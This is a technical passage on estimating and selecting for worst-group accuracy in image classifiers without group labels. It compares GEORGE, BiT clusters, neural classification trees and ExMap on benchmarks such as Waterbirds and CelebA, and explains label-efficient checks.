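Another label-free signal is the model's accuracy on its worst cluster, which GEORGE uses to choose a checkpoint. Sohoni and colleagues compared it with accuracy on the worst true group:

| Dataset | ERM, worst cluster | ERM, worst group | GEORGE, worst cluster | GEORGE, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| U-MNIST | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
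| CelebA | 56.7% | 40.3% | 70.8% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on the worst cluster reveals failure fairly well. On CelebA, the ERM model's average accuracy is 95.7%, so 56.7% on one cluster clearly shows that something is wrong. However, that figure overestimates the model's true worst-group accuracy by 16 points.

The cause is the same dilution as in training. A cluster's accuracy is a weighted average over the groups in it. Suppose a model is 40% accurate on the minority and 90% on the majority, regardless of where the examples lie in the embedding. Accuracy would be 43.5% in a cluster with a precision of 0.93 (93% minority examples), 73.5% at a precision of 0.33, and 83% at 0.14. If the attribute is so entangled that every cluster contains the class's usual 5% of minority examples, accuracy would be 87.5% in all of them. The worst cluster would then look no worse than the class as a whole, so its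 accuracy would give no warning.

GEORGE's estimate on CelebA was closer to the truth than this example would suggest, but partly for the wrong reason. If the worst cluster was the one with 14% men, and the model was as accurate on those men as on blond men generally, its accuracy on the blond women in the cluster must have been only about 59%. The low estimate therefore mostly reflects women whose hair was hard to classify.

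BiT's clusters put the same ERM model's worst-group accuracy at 33.9%, below the true 40.3%. Mixing groups can't explain an estimate that is too low. If the worst cluster was the mostly male one, and the model was 80% accurate on the few women in it, then the model was right on about 30% of the men in the cluster and 61% of the men outside it. This rough calculation assumes that the cluster's precision and recall carry over to the test set, but it fits the earlier finding that the missed men were relatively easy. Perhaps BiT groups some men with women because networks represent them as more similar to women, in which case the gender cue would mislead the classifier less on them.

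The estimate can also be too low because an unlabelled group does worse than any labelled one, as the barred 7s did on U-MNIST. Chance also lowers the estimate when there are many small clusters, but measuring the worst cluster again on new images removes that effect.

Sohoni and colleagues propose estimating the improvement by comparing worst-cluster accuracy before and after retraining. On CelebA the estimate is close, with an estimated gain of 14.1 points and a true gain of 13.4. On Waterbirds the estimated gain is 1.5 points and the true gain is 12.9, so someone without group labels would have concluded that GEORGE barely helped.

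### Choosing a model by its own groups

Model selection only requires a signal that ranks models correctly, even if its accuracy estimates are wrong. Sohoni and colleagues found that worst-cluster accuracy usually followed worst-group accuracy closely during training. The exception was CelebA with the ERM clusters.

Neural classification trees use a similar signal, the accuracy on the tree's worst branch. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports the rank correlation between this accuracy and true worst-group accuracy across a model's training epochs, where 1 means that both rank the epochs in the same order. The two accuracy columns are for trees with one split.

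| Dataset | Rank correlation | Worst-branch accuracy, validation set | True worst-group accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| U-MNIST | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The estimates are off by up to 16 points in either direction, but their ranking is nearly correct on three datasets. The correlation is weakest on U-MNIST, where the first network already classifies many of the rare 8s correctly.

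Ranking the epochs of one run is also an easy test, because both accuracies tend to rise as training proceeds. The paper used this signal to choose all its training settings and still got high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which is better evidence.

The paper's rule for adding another level to the tree also makes a sensible allowance for noise. It accepts a deeper tree unless worst-branch accuracy falls more than

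1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

below the best value so far, where p is that best value and n is the number of images in the worst branch. With p = 80% and n = 100, the tolerance is 7.8 points. Differences smaller than this say little about which model is better, and many published gains are smaller.

Heatmap clusters can serve the same purpose. Just Train Twice normally needs group labels to choose its settings, and without them it scored 62.5% on Waterbirds. Chakraborty and colleagues used ExMap's clusters in place of the labels and got 86.9%, compared with 86.7% for true labels. But the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are balanced, so per-class accuracy alone would reveal a model's reliance on them. The same test on CelebA would be more convincing.

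### Checks that need few or no labels

Repeating the procedure with different random seeds can expose arbitrary clusters, but stable clusters can still be wrong. On CelebA, GEORGE produced an impure cluster for blond men in every run.

Random groups are a useful baseline. Sohoni and colleagues gave theirs the same sizes as the true groups, but someone without group labels can use the cluster sizes instead. Comparing a model retrained with the clusters to one retrained with random groups still requires a trustworthy measure of worst-group accuracy. It is simpler to compare the original model's accuracy on the clusters with its accuracy on random groups, which requires no retraining. If a model is 90% accurate on a class, the worst of 20 random groups of 100 images will typically have an accuracy of about 84%, so a cluster at 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. This check is meaningless for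 clusters based on the model's errors or loss component, because they differ in accuracy by construction.

Looking at the images is the most direct way to find out what a cluster contains, and it is how Yang and colleagues noticed the insects on green leaves. Inspection works well when clusters are pure. In a random sample of 20 images from BiT's cluster for blond men, about 19 would show men. In a sample of 20 from GEORGE's cluster, about three would, compared with about one in 20 random images of blond people, and few viewers would notice the difference. Reliably distinguishing the underlying shares of men, 14% and 6%, takes about 200 images from each set.

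If someone already suspects an attribute, labelling a small sample is more reliable than any of these signals. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using such a sample to choose between clusterings, which would have favoured BiT on CelebA. Fifty labels from a cluster are enough to tell a precision of 14% from one of 93%. Estimating recall takes more labels because it requires finding the examples that the cluster missed. Only about 1.9% of the blond people outside BiT's cluster are men, so finding ten of these men takes over 500 labels.

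Even mediocre clusters can reduce the number of labels needed. Finding 100 blond men takes about 1,750 labels in a random sample of blond people, 710 in GEORGE's cluster and 110 in BiT's. But the men in a cluster may be harder to classify than other blond men, as they seem to be with BiT, so measuring accuracy only on them would underestimate the model's accuracy on the whole group. A fair estimate also needs some labels from outside the cluster, with the results from inside and outside weighted by their shares of the group.

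A small set of examples with carefully checked class labels can show whether a low-accuracy cluster consists of mislabelled images. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a cluster of mislabelled images should have very few members in the checked set. They also suggest discarding low-accuracy clusters smaller than the rarest real group, if its size is known. With small clusters removed, GEORGE still improved on ERM by three points on U-MNIST and four points of AUROC on ISIC, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had examples. They did not try this on Waterbirds, where even a low rate of labelling errors would produce more mislabelled images than there are waterbirds on land.
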